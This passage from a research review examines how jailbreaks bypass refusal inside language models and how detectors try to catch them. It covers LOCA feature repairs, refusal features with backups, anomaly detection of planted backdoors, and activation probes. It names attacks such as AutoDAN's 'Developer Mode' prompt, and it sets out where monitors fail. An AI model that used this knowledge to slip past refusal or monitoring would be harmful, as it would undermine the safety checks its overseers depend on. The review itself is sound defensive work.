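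Two earlier ways of ranking features, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the same task, offer a fairer comparison. Lee and colleagues' method ranks features by their influence on the refusal direction, while Yeo and colleagues' method uses the difference in probability between the first words of the refusal and those of the harmful answer. Both methods combine gradients across all the tokens and choose all 20 changes at once, and both often failed to produce a refusal after those changes.

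To find out which difference mattered, Kumar and Ahuja built two simpler versions of LOCA and tested them on Gemma. One averaged the gradient over tokens, and the other kept a separate gradient for each token but ranked the changes only once. The full method beat both on every measure, so treating tokens separately and recalculating after each change both help. The extra computation is modest, since LOCA takes about seven seconds per jailbreak on one GPU and the earlier methods take two.

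### Which tokens the search selects

In early layers, LOCA mostly selected tokens in the user's message, without strongly favouring words or punctuation. In the middle layers, it selected more of the template tokens after the message, and the message tokens it selected were almost all punctuation. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the request's tokens largely determine the refusal signal in early layers, and that in later layers the signal is mostly at the template tokens but can also appear at punctuation within the message.

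This agrees with evidence that refusal forms after the instruction ends. But the preference for punctuation arises partly because the team classified every template token as punctuation. A shift towards the template would therefore count as a shift towards punctuation, even if full stops and commas in the message had no special importance.

### One attack explained at two layers

Kumar and Ahuja's case study uses an AutoDAN prompt that tells Llama it is in a privileged "Developer Mode", then asks about obtaining weapons illegally. They ran LOCA on it at layer 11 and again at layer 3. The table lists the changes in order, with the divergence from the refused request after each one.

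| Layer | Token | What usually activates the feature | Change | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant" in the template | The end of a harmful request | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | Punctuation in the message | Requests to write code | −1.48 | 0.04 (refuses) |
| 3 | Part of "fabricating" | Generic text, no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | "assistant" in the template | Newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
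| 3 | Punctuation in the message | Text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | An earlier full stop | Text about chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | End-of-turn marker | Harmless chat questions | +0.70 | 0.40 (refuses) |

The explanation at layer 11 is easy to follow. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the attack suppressed a refusal concept and made the request resemble a harmless coding task.

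The layer 3 explanation is much less convincing. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the attack strengthened harmless concepts at important tokens, and that the change at "fabricating", part of an instruction to invent missing information, shows the model treated fabrication as harmless. But the feature changed at that token responds to generic text with no clear pattern. The last change is even stranger, because it restores refusal by strengthening a feature for harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misinterpreted that feature.

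"Fabricating" also belongs to the attack text, so its counterpart in the plain request is presumably an unrelated token. Copying a value from that token may help produce a refusal, but it doesn't restore anything the attack removed from "Fabricating".

### From a repair to a mechanism

In the worked example of four attack types, finding which signal restores refusal when reset narrows down how the attack worked. Researchers could interpret LOCA's changes the same way if the feature labels are correct.

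The explanation of the attack in the case study depends on how the features are labelled. Kumar and Ahuja describe the first feature, at layer 11, both as active on harmful requests and as a refusal concept. If it represents harm, the attack may have bypassed refusal by keeping the model from representing the request as harmful. If it represents refusal, the attack may have suppressed the refusal signal or disconnected it from the model's representation of harm. The feature is active at the template's "assistant" token, around where refusal seems to form, which slightly favours the refusal label. The coding feature could help push the model to comply or make the request seem less harmful. The model refused only after both features were changed, so more than one mechanism may have contributed.

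*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) also provides evidence of suppression. It studies features that a harmful prompt would normally activate but that other active features keep inactive. Attribution graphs and probes do not reveal such a feature while it is inactive, but LOCA can if the feature was active on the plain request.

Swain and Dutta compared refused requests with successful PAIR rewrites in five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. With the rewrites, the safety features that ranked highest on their measure received two to four times as much inhibition from other features, and their activation fell by up to 80%. Part of the fall could come from averaging over longer prompts, but that would not explain the rise in inhibition. When they strengthened the inhibiting features without changing the prompt, the safety features became less active and the models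 complied more often. Strengthening random features had no such effect.

These results are good evidence that inhibiting safety features can contribute to a jailbreak. They don't show whether the attack is a bypass or an override, because the team selected features by comparing refused harmful prompts with benign ones, and that comparison cannot separate features that represent harm from features that represent refusal.

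Even with correct labels, a repair can restore refusal without reversing what the attack did. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change the output by activating a pathway that normally plays no part in the behaviour. Other researchers dispute this interpretation of one of their cases, but the same thing could happen with any method that patches only part of an activation.

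Selecting a change for the size of its effect can also produce one whose effect is larger than the network's own. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, re-examined a sentiment study in which copying one learned direction had 109.8% of the effect of copying the whole activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the whole's only if the rest counteracts it. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding larger effects.

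LOCA is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't learn new directions and is designed to match the output for the plain request. But it selects changes that favour refusal and can leave out others at the same tokens that favour compliance. Copying the whole activation at the tokens LOCA selected would test for this. If the model then complied, the refusal LOCA produced would have depended on leaving out those other changes.

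### Refusal features with backups

The compensation that can hide an attention head's importance also occurs between whole attention layers, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that compensation for individual heads is common across ordinary text but imperfect.

Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found this kind of redundancy among refusal features in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They looked for groups of features whose removal made a model stop refusing. Some features in these groups were inactive on the prompt until the team suppressed others, yet leaving them out of the group made the removal much less effective. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect.

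Testing features one at a time can miss the importance of a feature that has a backup. Suppose, for example, that the refusal signal is $A + B$, where $B$ is a backup that equals $3 - A$ when $A$ is below 3 and zero otherwise. On the plain request, $A$ is 3 and $B$ is 0. Removing $A$ raises $B$ to 3, so the signal stays at 3, and removing $B$ changes nothing. These separate tests would suggest that neither feature matters, although removing both eliminates the signal. Similar redundancy may have affected the failed ablations in Wagle and colleagues' attribution graphs.

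LOCA would miss the backup as well. If a jailbreak held both features at zero, only $A$ would differ from its value on the plain request. LOCA would restore $A$, and the model would refuse. The explanation would be sufficient but would omit that the attack also had to suppress the backup.

The dormant features in these models may not be backup detectors of harm. When the team removed the other features in Llama, most of the dormant ones became active at the first token of the text. That token comes before the request and cannot carry information about it, so the activity there must be a response to the removal. The features could still affect refusal, because later tokens can attend to the first one.

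Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another explanation of apparent backup. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models and gradually weakened the main signal instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Most were already counteracting the main signal, so weakening it reduced their opposing effect, and no separate backup had to switch on. Refusal features might behave similarly. A feature that responds gradually can still appear inactive until its input crosses the threshold at which the autoencoder counts it as active.

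The results are also uncertain because a repeat with new autoencoders could find different features and give them different meanings. Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that two autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. When three people labelled a sample of the Llama features by type of harm, their majority labels matched the labels based on activations only 13.4% of the time.

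### Why LOCA cannot screen new prompts

LOCA can diagnose an attack only after someone has identified it, because it needs the plain request as a reference and an incoming prompt doesn't come with one. The method also assumes that refusal is the right outcome. If someone paired a harmless prompt with a refused request, LOCA would search for changes that made the model refuse the harmless prompt, so finding such changes wouldn't show that the prompt was an attack.

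If another language model extracted the plain request from each incoming prompt, an operator could give that request to the original model and see whether it refused, without examining any activations.

Researchers can use paired prompts in advance to build a defence that doesn't need a reference later. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used 2,020 pairs, each comparing a harmful request with the same request wrapped in an attack. They selected sparse autoencoder features that changed consistently at the request's tokens, then used the average changes to steer the model towards its state on plain requests. The training pairs covered only five attacks, but the defence also worked on others, including ones that completely rewrote the request. On those attacks, it outperformed steering with ordinary activations in all four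 models tested.

This general repair often needed tens to hundreds of features, while LOCA needed about six to repair a single Llama jailbreak. The general repair also steers the model without first checking whether a prompt is an attack, so it can affect harmless requests. As Assogba and colleagues increased protection, the models followed ordinary instructions less well. This tradeoff suggests that many jailbreaks depend partly on the same features that models use to follow legitimate instructions.

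## Detecting an unusual mechanism instead of a harmful topic

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only a set of trusted inputs, on which the operator is confident that the model behaves normally. Unlike Kumar and Ahuja's search, it does not need the plain request behind each attack, which a live service does not have. It flags a new input if the model seems to have produced its output through a different internal mechanism than it uses on the trusted inputs, even if the output looks ordinary. Researchers have detected planted backdoors very accurately this way, but the team with the best results did not test its method on jailbreaks.

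### The same output for a different reason

Paul Christiano set out the idea, based on joint work with Mark Xu, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows but may not report.

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In every trusted case, the cameras show the diamond because it is still there. A thief could take the diamond and produce the same images by tampering with the cameras or leaving a fake. The model would then predict those images for a different reason. The aim is to detect that difference without listing every possible trick in advance.

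Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while the mechanistic kind looks for unusual processing. A model can handle a strange input in its normal way, or an innocuous one abnormally. Let $f(x)$ be some measure of the model's output, such as how strongly it favours complying, and let $D$ be the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, the task is to find how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}[f(x)]$$

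comes from the same reasons that make $f$ vary within $D$.

For jailbreaks, the trusted set could be harmless requests that the model answers. A detector would then check whether the model is answering a new request for the usual reasons, so it wouldn't need a list of harmful topics or text that looks harmful. This could help most with disconnection, because harmless requests shouldn't combine a harm signal with compliance. Unregistered harm is harder to detect, because the harm, refusal and compliance signals all look the same as they would for a harmless request. Only the step that hid the harm, such as decoding a cipher, could look unusual.

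ARC wanted to base detection on an explanation of the model's normal behaviour, but had no satisfactory definition of an explanation. Practical detectors use statistical substitutes for such an explanation. ARC also suggested backdoors as a test case. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains a model to show when its input contains a trigger. Researchers who plant a backdoor know which outputs it caused, so they can score a detector exactly.

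### Models trained to err for certain names

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt named one kind of character and to use a faulty rule when it named another. The tasks included questions about arithmetic, science, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

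An earlier version of this test used only two names, Alice and Bob. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version, but notes that a detector could succeed just by identifying the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with 12 new names of each kind. A good detector had to accept unfamiliar names and harder questions while still flagging the faulty rule.

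The team compared two main kinds of information, the model's activations and attribution scores. The attribution scores estimate how the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No" would change if each attention head produced its average output. They use the same kind of gradient approximation as edge attribution patching.

They then measured how unusual each set of numbers was, often with the Mahalanobis distance. For an activation $h$, and trusted activations with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, this is:

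$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where trusted activations vary little. Suppose the trusted activations have mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The activation (3, 0) is then at distance 3 from the mean, while (0, 10) is at distance 1, although its Euclidean distance is greater. The local outlier factor instead compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. The table shows the average AUROC across tasks.

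| Information used | Measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution scores | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution scores | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |

Attribution did about as well as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama, but it provided some different information. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for an activation-based and an attribution-based detector. In some cases where activations did no better than chance, attribution did modestly better. On Mistral, EleutherAI found this advantage mainly in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Combining the two did not improve average performance.

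Detection performance depended more on the task than on the detector. Averaged over detectors, AUROC was 0.86 to 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks for both models. On the other five, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 for Mistral and from 0.42 to 0.53 for Llama. Three of Llama's poor results say little about the detectors because the model had not learned to use the faulty rule on those tasks. Their scores appear to be included in the table's averages, which makes the detectors look worse on Llama than they were. On the other two tasks, populations and sentiment, Llama had learned the rule and the detectors were still close to chance.

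The most relevant result for jailbreaks comes from questions where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer. The output is then the same under either rule, yet the activation-based local outlier factor on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.841 on these questions, compared with 0.807 where the answers differed. A detector can therefore find an unusual process behind an ordinary answer, although this one may instead have detected the model's recognition of a Bob-like name, because every prompt with such a name called for the faulty rule.

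### Perturbing the weights

A different approach measures how the model's answers respond to small changes in its weights, without examining activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (ICML 2026), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani reason that if two inputs rely on the same mechanism, disturbing that mechanism should affect both. They adapt influence functions, a statistical tool normally used to estimate how a training example affects a model's behaviour.

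The method works as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to every trusted and test input.
2. Change the weights slightly, using random noise, a gradient from separate clean data, and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. Measure the loss for each recorded answer, which is high when the altered model finds that answer improbable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 1,000 to 2,000 times, to get a sequence of losses for each input.
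5. Correlate the test input's losses with those of each trusted input, and flag the test input if the average correlation is low.

For a test input $x$ with recorded answer $\hat{y}$, trusted set $T$ and altered weights $w$, the basic score is:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{z \in T} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

The sampling procedure comes from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025). It samples nearby weights to avoid the classical calculation, which requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight and isn't practical for a large network. The score is based on the model's own answer instead of the correct one, so it reflects what the model did, and new inputs need no labels.

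Here are invented losses for three inputs under four sets of altered weights:

| Input | Weights 1 | Weights 2 | Weights 3 | Weights 4 | Correlation with trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Anomalous | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The ordinary input has higher losses than the trusted one, but the two sets of losses rise and fall together. The anomalous input's losses follow a different pattern, so the detector would flag it.

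### Why a backdoor should stand out

Keenan and colleagues attribute the low correlation to a backdoor's likely position in the space of possible weights. Changing the weights in "sharp" directions quickly increases the loss on trusted inputs, while changing them in "flat" directions hardly affects it. To keep a backdoor hidden, an attacker must leave normal performance intact, so training should place the backdoor mostly in flat directions, whereas ordinary answers depend more on sharp ones.

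If $g_z$ and $g_x$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, and $H$ is the curvature of the trusted loss, then approximately:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z), \ell(x)\big) \approx g_z^{\top} (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1} g_x$$

The settings $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the samples are from the original weights. The formula inverts the curvature, so flat directions have more influence. Gradients that lie entirely in different directions of curvature have zero covariance.

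In practice they overlap. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 99 and 0, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$. The formula multiplies the product of the gradients' first coordinates by 0.01 and the product of their second coordinates by 1, then adds the results. Let the gradients be (5, 0.1) for a trusted input, (4, 0.1) for an ordinary one and (0.5, 3) for a backdoored one. The covariance with the trusted input is 0.21 for the ordinary input and 0.325 for the backdoored one, so covariance would wrongly rank the backdoored input as closer to the trusted one. The correlations are about 1.0 for the ordinary input and 0.21 for the backdoored one. The team uses correlation by default because it corrects for the backdoored input's much larger fluctuations.

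Keenan and colleagues checked the argument in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for ordinary images, but it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share for backdoored images. The derivation assumes an invertible curvature matrix, which real neural networks do not have, so they offer it as intuition rather than proof. They have not checked the geometry in a large model.

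### Results on planted backdoors

The image tests covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset. Their measure, the defence effectiveness rating, combines the fall in the attack success rate with any loss of accuracy on normal images:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 94% to 90% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. The best version of functional attribution that checks images one at a time also averages 0.93. Two simpler versions scored 0.89 and 0.91, and the next best method scored 0.83.

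These scores are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest score, which requires knowing which test images contain the backdoor trigger. The advantage was also smaller when few training images contained the trigger. With the trigger in only 0.1% of them, the best version scored 0.63 and the next best method 0.59.

For language models, the team trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed hostile reply when a trigger appeared. The table compares AUROCs, with ranges covering three stages of training.

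| Trigger | Model | Functional attribution | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.999–1.000 | 0.834–0.972 |
| A fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.987–0.992 | 0.825–0.976 |
| A biography of a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| A fixed tag, with disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The results, though they look excellent, don't show that the method detects an unusual mechanism behind an ordinary output. The triggered reply was always the same phrase, and the team excluded triggered prompts that failed to produce it and clean prompts that did. A text search for the phrase would therefore have an AUROC of exactly 1. The method measures loss on the reply, so it may partly be separating one short, repeated phrase from ordinary answers.

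Another test by Keenan and colleagues avoids this problem. They used a quirky addition model in which Alice judges sums correctly and Bob expects the first digit to be one higher, so that 12 + 14 = 36. Both characters answer only "True" or "False". With only Alice's answers in the trusted set, functional attribution separated the two characters perfectly. However, the test used the same two names and question difficulty as training. Johnston and colleagues' activation-based detectors also reached an AUROC of 1.0 on addition, with new names and harder questions, so Keenan and colleagues' result doesn't show an advantage for perturbing the weights.

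### From backdoors to jailbreaks

The tests closest to jailbreak detection used adversarial images, which contain small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. Like jailbreaks, they attack a model only through its input. On one small image classifier, functional attribution detected four such attacks with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98. These tests used a version of the method that compares a whole batch of test images with one another, so they don't show how well the method would work on inputs checked as they arrive. Keenan and colleagues call their evidence on anything other than backdoors preliminary.

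EleutherAI got weaker results with the Mahalanobis distance on activations. The AUROC was about 0.8 on a standard image classifier and no better than chance on one built to resist adversarial images. If language models behave similarly, detection could fail on the models that are hardest to attack.

The argument about flat directions also transfers poorly from backdoors to jailbreaks. An attacker trains a backdoor to leave other behaviour unchanged, but a jailbreak has to use the model's existing mechanisms. If an attack relies on the model's ordinary tendency to continue text, as forced opening words seem to, disturbing that tendency would also affect harmless answers. The losses for the jailbreak and the trusted inputs might then change together.

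ARC also proposed a harder test that is more like a jailbreak, in which an unmodified model can produce the same behaviour in two natural ways. For example, a character in a story might answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the information, or because the model predicts that the character would lack it. Good results on backdoors are weak evidence that a method can make distinctions like this.

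Trusted inputs are also difficult to choose. If the trusted set contains no role-play or encoded text, a detector may flag every harmless request that uses them, but if it contains many such requests, a jailbreak that uses the same abilities may look normal. Real traffic added to the set may include undetected attacks. When images with the same trigger as the attack made up 5% of the trusted set, the AUROC of functional attribution's basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931, although images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

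ARC anticipated false alarms. If no one tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a detector might flag a clever new defence against a thief as readily as camera tampering. Functional attribution also responds to unfamiliar images that nobody has attacked. With a modified loss, it distinguished images in familiar datasets from images in very different ones with an AUROC of about 0.81 to 0.94. This helps find unfamiliar inputs, but it would cause false alarms in a jailbreak detector.

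In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff on text. They trained a guard model (a separate classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe) on data without jailbreaks. They combined its score with a measure of how unfamiliar the conversation was, and set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The results below are for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B.

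| Monitor | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 98.4% |

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's trusted data reduced its false alarms on Swahili to 7.6%, without lowering its average detection rate across seven kinds of failure. This fix is easy once an operator has found the problem, but each new kind of harmless input could need its own. Perplexity, which measures only how improbable the text is, gave most of the improvement on jailbreaks with far fewer false alarms.

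Feng and colleagues took the activations from the guard model, not from a model answering the request. Their detector can therefore identify unusual conversations, but it can't show that a chat model complied for an unusual reason. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also treats jailbreaks as anomalies. Its detector uses an autoencoder trained to reconstruct a model's internal safety representations of safe inputs, and flags inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. It could also flag harmless inputs that are unfamiliar.

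A direct test of functional attribution would compare successful jailbreaks with harmless requests in the same wrappers, using replies of similar length and style. If both groups had equally low correlations with the trusted set, the method would be detecting the wrapper. If only the jailbreaks had low correlations, that would be good evidence that the model complied through an unusual mechanism.

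### The cost of each check

Perturbing the weights is slow because every input needs a forward pass through each altered version of the model. With 1,000 altered versions, Keenan and colleagues' method took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 processor. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In one image test, 250 versions worked nearly as well as the full number, so language models might also need fewer.

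Checking a million requests a day at 26 seconds each would require about 300 H100s running continuously. These timings average the time spent altering the weights over 939 inputs, so a request that arrived alone would take longer to check unless the operator had stored the altered weights in advance.

Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation-based monitor first and perturbing the weights only for the inputs it flags. If the monitor flagged 1% of the million requests, about three H100s could handle the second check. The second check could remove false alarms, but it would not catch jailbreaks that the first monitor missed.

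## Detectors that read activations, and what limits them

Another kind of detector uses much less compute. It calculates a score from activations that the model has already produced, without needing altered weights, an attribution graph or a matching plain request. An operator can therefore run it on every input, and companies now use such detectors on real traffic. The published results are hard to compare because the detectors don't all detect the same thing.

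### Harmful requests, attacks and successful attacks

A detector can look for harmful requests, for attacks, or only for attacks that succeed. The table shows where these targets differ.

| Input | Harmful request | Attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, which the model refuses | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful request in an attack, which the model refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
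| Harmful request in an attack, which the model answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless request in the same wrapper | No | No | No |

Benchmarks often merge these targets. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) is titled as a paper on jailbreak detection, but its harmful examples come from three standard collections of harmful requests, and it describes no attack applied to them. It states that detecting whether a jailbreak succeeds is out of scope. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) trains its classifier on prompts labelled as jailbreaks or benign, whether or not the model complied.

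Detectors can also predict whether the model's answer will contain harmful content, rather than whether the prompt is a jailbreak. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) does this before the model writes anything, using a set of safety-related neurons. This approach also covers plain harmful requests that the model answers, which a jailbreak detector could ignore.

Luo and colleagues found that successful attacks can be the hardest to detect. The choice of target therefore matters, because a detection rate averaged over all attempts would hide this difficulty.

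### What each signal could reveal

The four attack types defined earlier roughly predict what each kind of detector can catch. The table assumes that the detector measures its signal accurately.

| What triggers the detector | Unregistered harm | Disconnection | Suppression | Outweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal before the reply | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Harm signal in the request | Misses | Catches | Catches | Catches |
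| Harm signal together with signs of an attack | Misses | Catches familiar attacks | Catches familiar attacks | Catches familiar attacks |
| Signs of an attack alone | Catches familiar attacks | Catches familiar attacks | Catches familiar attacks | Catches familiar attacks |
| Harm signal during the reply | Catches if the model registers harm in its own answer | Catches | Catches | Catches |

*HiddenDetect* (2025) measures how closely the activations at each layer resemble the wording of a refusal, and flags a prompt if the resemblance is strong. It should therefore catch GCG and PAIR more easily than DeepInception, because of the three attacks, only DeepInception weakened the main refusal head that He and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B. Reading several layers could help if an attack suppresses refusal in only some of them.

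*JBShield* (2025) looks for a harm concept and a jailbreak concept, and flags a prompt only when both are active. This should reduce false alarms on harmless requests that are framed in unusual ways. Suppose the harm measure wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts and the jailbreak measure 4%. If their errors are independent, only 0.2% of harmless prompts trigger both. But requiring both also misses more attacks. If each measure independently catches 90% of attacks, only 81% of attacks trigger both.

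A detector that requires a harm signal also misses harmful prompts that don't produce one. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal in Llama was about as low for CodeAttack prompts as for benign ones. If JBShield's harm concept behaves the same way, the detector would miss that attack even if it clearly recognised the wrapper.

GAVEL extends this approach by letting operators write rules that combine small concepts measured in the activations. An operator can forbid a particular combination without training a new detector for it. A rule can work only as well as the measurements of its concepts.

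Some detectors need no labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected existing neurons in open models by looking at what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

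### Patterns across layers

Kadali and Papalexakis look for any pattern that separates jailbreaks from benign prompts, without deciding in advance what it represents. At each layer, they stack the activations from many prompts into a three-dimensional array and break it into 20 components:

$$X_{ntk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{kr}$$

Here $n$ indexes the prompt, $t$ the token position and $k$ the coordinate of the activation. Each component is a pattern over tokens and coordinates, and $a_{nr}$ is the strength of pattern $r$ in prompt $n$. Suppose one pattern is zero at the first token and (2, 1) at the second. In a prompt where its strength is 3, it contributes (6, 3) at the second token. A simple classifier uses the 20 strengths for each prompt to predict whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

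Kadali and Papalexakis report consistently high F1 scores in eight models, with good separation even in early layers. They don't report a false positive rate for this classifier.

The choice of models makes it unclear what the classifier detects. Several were base models, which have no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat, and another was a Llama model with its refusal behaviour removed. Since the separation appeared in these models too, it can't depend on a refusal signal. It could come from a harm signal, but early layers would also separate the prompts if jailbreaks had distinctive wording. Stacking prompts in one array requires a common length, so the components could also reflect prompt length.

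The team also tested a defence that skips any layer whose classifier gives a jailbreak probability above 0.7. They used the Llama model without refusal behaviour, so that its own safety training would not affect the result. Skipping whole layers prevented harmful answers to 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted answers to six of 100 benign prompts. Skipping only the attention part of each layer prevented 61 harmful answers and disrupted eight benign ones.

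These figures may make the defence look better than it is. The team counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent replies to jailbreaks as successful defences. They give no success rate without the defence, so some of the 78 attacks might have failed anyway. Six disruptions in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. A control that skipped the same number of random layers would show whether the classifier had found the layers that matter.

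The test prompts came from the same collection as the jailbreaks in the training data, so the test gives little evidence about new kinds of attack. Neither set included optimised suffixes or PAIR. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used personas or role-play and repeated their instructions throughout the prompt.

### Changes in uncertainty across a prompt

Nikolenko and colleagues measured how a model's uncertainty changes as it reads. They took the activation at each token in a middle layer and passed it straight to the part of the model that normally turns the final activation into word probabilities. This shortcut, called the logit lens, gives a rough prediction of the next token at that layer. The entropy of the prediction is:

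$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is low when one token is much more likely than the rest, and high when many are about equally likely. The team found that average entropy separated harmful from benign prompts inconsistently across models. Measures based on the direction in which entropy changes worked better. One of these, which they call monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens where entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

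Suppose the entropies at five tokens are 5.0, 4.2, 4.4, 3.1 and 2.8, and harmful prompts typically show a decline. Three of the four steps go down, so monotonicity is 0.75. Kendall's τ, another of the team's measures, compares every pair of tokens instead of only neighbours. Entropy falls in nine of the ten pairs and rises in one, so τ is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8.

The team compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of ordinary prompts, then replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful requests. The table gives the average AUROC for monotonicity.

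| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts resembling harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank harmless prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones. For Llama, the AUROC fell to 0.090 on StrongREJECT, one of the three sets of harmful requests. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the measure captures the structure of prompts rather than whether their meaning is harmful. They present it as a diagnostic, not a finished detector. They set no threshold, so the measure has no false positive rate.

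Harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen but rising entropy in Gemma, so an operator would have to check the direction of change for each model, and perhaps again after further training. Support for the claim that middle layers carry the strongest signal also varies by model. From the middle layer to the last, the AUROC for Kendall's τ fell from 0.796 to 0.458 in Gemma, but only from 0.752 to 0.743 in Qwen.

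### Whether detectors learn wording instead of harm

*False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that probes in general have the same problem, because those trained to detect malicious prompts learn instruction formats and trigger words, so they fail on unfamiliar data. The paper supports this with two controls. Simple classifiers that count short sequences of words performed about as well as the probes, which suggests that the original task did not require understanding. The researchers also tested probes on versions of the data that kept the form but not the harmful meaning.

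Several results above fit this explanation, including the reversed scores on lookalike prompts and the separation in models with no safety training. The explanation is also consistent with the training-free head detector's many false alarms on harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse.

A model can still represent harm even if a probe trained to detect harm learns wording instead. In the steering test from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the model's judgement of harm changed although the wording of the request did not. But if wording separates the training examples as well as harm does, training can select a direction that tracks wording.

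Training data can reduce the problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as requests to explain a historical breach. The probe they selected for further study wrongly flagged 6.71% of new questions of this type, compared with 14.09% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the same questions.

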